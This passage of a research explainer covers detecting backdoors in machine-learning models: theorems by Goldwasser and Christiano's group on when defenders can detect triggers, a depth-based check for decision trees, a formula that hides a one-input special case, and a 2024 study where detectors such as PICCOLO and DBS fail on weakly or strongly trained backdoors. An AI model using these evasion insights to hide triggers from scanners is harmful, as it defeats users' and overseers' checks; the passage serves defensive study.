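The defender can get close to this limit by drawing a random sample of inputs, recording the function's outputs on them, and using only those examples to predict the output for the input in question. It repeats this with new samples and takes a majority vote of the predictions. Because f* differs from f so rarely, most samples include no input where the two differ. The vote therefore tends to predict the original output, f(x*), which differs from the backdoored one.

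In the proof, each sample has about 1/(5ε) inputs, and with enough votes the defender loses at most about a 15dε fraction of games. If d is 1,000 and ε is one in a million, each sample has about 200,000 inputs and the defender wins at least about 98.5% of games. A rarer backdoor is easier to detect because the defender can take larger samples without including inputs that the backdoor affects.

The theorem is of little practical reassurance for language models, because their VC dimension is probably enormous. If that dimension were 10 billion, the same guarantee would apply only to backdoors that affect at most one input in 10 trillion. This defence also takes exponential time.

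It does show why being given an input helps. The defender can compare the answer on that input with what the function's behaviour elsewhere predicts, without having to find the trigger. Someone who has only the weights must first find an input where the two disagree, and Goldwasser and colleagues' theorems about visible weights show that even deciding whether a backdoor exists can be infeasible without such an input.

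Whether an efficient defence exists depends on the class of functions. Christiano and colleagues prove that one exists for any class that an efficient algorithm can learn from random examples. They also prove that, if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, there is no efficient defence for the class of all polynomial-size circuits. This class includes programs scrambled by indistinguishability obfuscation, which prevents any efficient algorithm from telling which of two identically behaving programs was scrambled. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their construction, but could produce a network that is hard to understand in a looser sense.

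Like the support-gap check, their defence for decision trees looks at how the function computed one answer. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. A uniformly random input reaches a particular leaf at depth k with probability 2^(−k). A backdoor that affects very few inputs therefore needs a deep leaf, so the defender flags any input that reaches one.

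For example, suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and the defender flags any input that reaches a leaf deeper than 20. A random input to a clean tree is flagged at most 1,000 × 2^(−21), or about 0.05%, of the time. If the backdoor affects at most one input in 2^41 (about 2 trillion), the defender also misses the trigger at most about 0.05% of the time.

Looking for rarely used parts can miss a hidden rule. Christiano and colleagues describe a logical formula, found by Thomas Read, that has a special case for exactly one input. Every gate receives each possible combination of its inputs at least one-eighth of the time. A checker who examined the gates one by one would find nothing rare, although rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes the special case. A language model could in principle contain a rule hidden in the same way, through a combination of features that are each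 common.

The theorems also don't cover small shifts in probability. Christiano and colleagues suggest extending the game to numerical outputs by requiring the trigger to change the output by at least 1. By that definition, a rule that moves a probability from 0.45 to 0.55 isn't a backdoor.

### When training strength differs from the benchmark

Existing detectors can fail on much simpler backdoors than those in these proofs. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether detectors that do well on a standard benchmark can also detect backdoors that an attacker trained more weakly or more strongly than usual. Two of the detectors, PICCOLO and DBS, use gradients to search for a trigger. The third, Meta Classifier, learns to recognise backdoored models from summary statistics of their weights.

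The benchmark was a set of 140 sentiment classifiers from the TrojAI competition, half of them backdoored.

| Detector | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models passed |
|---|---|---|
| PICCOLO | 81% | 96% |
| DBS | 69% | 83% |
| Meta Classifier | 69% | 100% |

Yan and colleagues then trained their own backdoored models to classify film reviews and hate speech, using a rare word, a whole sentence or an unusual sentence structure as the trigger. They tested three detectors on each pairing of task and trigger, which gave 18 combinations. Weaker and stronger training each made the backdoor harder to detect than moderate training did in 12 of the 18. In one hate-speech setting, Meta Classifier's detection rate fell from 100% to 0%. PICCOLO flagged almost none of the film-review models even after moderate training, so its 81% on the benchmark was a poor guide to its performance on a similar task.

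The detectors failed for different reasons. Yan and colleagues found that strong training can make a model respond only to the exact trigger, so nearby candidates give a gradient search no direction to follow. Strong training also changes the weights so much that they no longer resemble the examples Meta Classifier was trained on. After weak training, the search might reach the real trigger but not identify it, because the model's loss on the attacker's label is still high (about 5.0 in one case, compared with 0.6 after moderate training). A loss that high is puzzling, since weak training continued until the backdoor worked on 70% of triggered inputs. For the average to reach 5.0, the model would typically have to give the attacker's label a probability below one in a million on the other 30%.

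These experiments used one small model, RoBERTa-base, and only classification tasks, so the exact rates may not apply to scanners for chat models. But newer detectors, including ConfGuard and functional attribution, also did worse when the training data contained fewer poisoned examples.

Yan and colleagues suggest training detectors like Meta Classifier on backdoors of varying strength. Evaluations could also vary the strength and report both the worst and the average detection rate.
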